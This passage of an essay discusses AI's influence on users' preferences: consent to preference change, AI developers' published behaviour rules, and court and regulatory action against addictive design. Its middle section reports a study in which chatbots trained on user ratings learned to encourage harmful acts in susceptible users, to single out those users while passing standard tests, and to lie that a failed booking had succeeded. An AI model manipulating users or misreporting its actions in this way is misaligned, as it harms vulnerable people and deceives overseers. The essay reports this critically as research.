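One answer is that the later self should decide, because she knows what both lives are like, but the AI may have led her to approve of the change. The earlier self is free of its influence, though she may be wrong about what is good for her. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served only his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

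The last objective in the table requires every self to agree. The AI's conduct must satisfy

EU_θ(conduct) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

for every state of mind θ that the person could reach, where EU_θ is the expected total as judged from that state. This protects Bob, but it could also prevent an AI from helping an addict. Suppose a smoker asks an AI to help him quit. In the middle of a craving, he would rather have no AI than one that keeps cigarettes from him. If that state of mind counts, a single craving is enough to block the help he asked for.

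Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about which preferences to have. Frankfurt's second-order desires are preferences of this kind, and they suggest a better test. The smoker wants different things at different times, but he also wants to lose his desire to smoke. An AI may reasonably help change a desire if the person asked for the change beforehand, understood how the AI would bring it about, and can stop it. The person's later approval is a useful further check, preferably when someone other than the AI asks for it. This test would permit a program that helps the smoker crave cigarettes less, but not a chatbot that talks the app user into enjoying late nights so that she stays online.

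Much of AI's influence on people is harder to consent to because nobody plans it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form preferences partly through interaction with their tools, so designers can't simply leave those preferences alone. They want designers to govern how preferences change, which includes making sure the changes are free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. They also note that medicine treats preferences shaped by addiction as legitimate targets of intervention. That is reasonable when a patient has chosen to enter a clinic, but a company that applied the same idea to users who hadn't asked for treatment would be deciding for them which of their wishes were symptoms.

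### Training on users' approval

A system can learn to manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it supported the idea. The model had already been through safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

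Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognize these users from their background details and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who tested such a model on typical users would see nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't distinguish it from the original model either.

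The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but it had a side effect when the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. The chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it had learned to lie that the booking had succeeded.

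When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An AI's claim to be acting for someone's good is therefore poor evidence that it is.

Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the ratings were unrealistic. The experiments show that training on approval can produce this targeting, but not how often it happens in commercial products. Still, if the app user gives a thumbs-up at midnight to a chatbot that tells her one more hour won't hurt, training on her rating could make it more likely to say so to people like her.

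### What developers say they do

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. If the app user had made both requests to ChatGPT, it should therefore follow the 11:30 one. OpenAI also wants the model to consider her long-term goals and lets it push back politely if a request seems to go against her interests, provided it respects her final decision. But a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so a company that built a bedtime app on OpenAI's models could have the model keep a lock in place even when the user asks to lift it.

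OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it intends to optimize for the user's benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" relies on the wellbeing view, and someone still has to decide which hours are beneficial.

Anthropic comes closer to the reflective-wish view. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. They want people to return to Claude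 as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

By the same reasoning, Claude should give some weight at 11:30 to what the app user said at noon. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life, so it would probably voice a concern and then let her in, much as ChatGPT would. The two standards could differ more over months of use. If she enjoyed talking to a chatbot every night and felt better afterward, but hated depending on it, the time might count as beneficial even though she didn't endorse it on reflection. Anthropic's standard also requires Claude to predict what a person would endorse, and Claude could get this wrong, as a friend might have with Emily, the unhappy chemistry student.

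Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Two examples are OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found that Claude risked leading people to act against their own values. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI has also set a standard for emotional reliance, which it defines as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, the company changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and clinicians' reviews, and they don't show how many poor responses remain.

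### Courts and regulators

Judges and regulators have started to reject the idea that heavy use shows a product is serving people well. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta and Google's YouTube both appealed in July 2026. Meta disputes the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict fits the wellbeing view because it was based on the harm to the woman, not on how often she had chosen to log in.

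Thirty-three states jointly sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had knowingly built features that addict children. States have also sued chatbot companies, as Kentucky did with Character.AI in January 2026.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms responsible for assessing and reducing the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks this law, partly because infinite scroll can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok says the finding is false. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports a possible fine of up to 6 percent of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance's 2025 turnover reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for.

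In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll. The concern about autopilot resembles Bernheim and Rangel's approach, since both discount only the choices people make without deliberating.

On November 6, the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about what its feed recommends. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok shows. This applies revealed preference literally, and the Commission objects because it can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. All three findings are preliminary.

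California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Lawmakers dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use. A suggested break gives a user a chance to act on her reflective wish but leaves the choice to her. However, the law would not require one during a forty-minute session at bedtime.

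### Is this paternalism?

Many adults enjoy infinite scroll and would still choose it after careful thought. A ban takes it from them to help other people. Regulators could also use the idea of autopilot against any entertainment they look down on, which is a version of the danger Bernheim and Rangel saw in letting governments overrule people's choices.

A platform that turns autoplay on by default has already made a decision for its users. A rule that it must start switched off would still let anyone who likes autoplay turn it on in a few seconds. An outright ban for adults is harder to defend because users who are happy with autoplay couldn't opt out. A ban for children is easier to defend, since adults already limit many of their choices and children have had less chance to learn how a habit can harm them.

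A law could also require any service that optimizes for engagement to offer a lock that users can undo only by giving notice in advance. Officials would not have to decide how people should spend their evenings. But the law would not help a user who never sets the lock because she is sure at noon each day that she will go to bed on time that night. The service could show her at noon how many of the last thirty nights she had stayed up later than she meant to, and ask whether she wanted a lock for that night.
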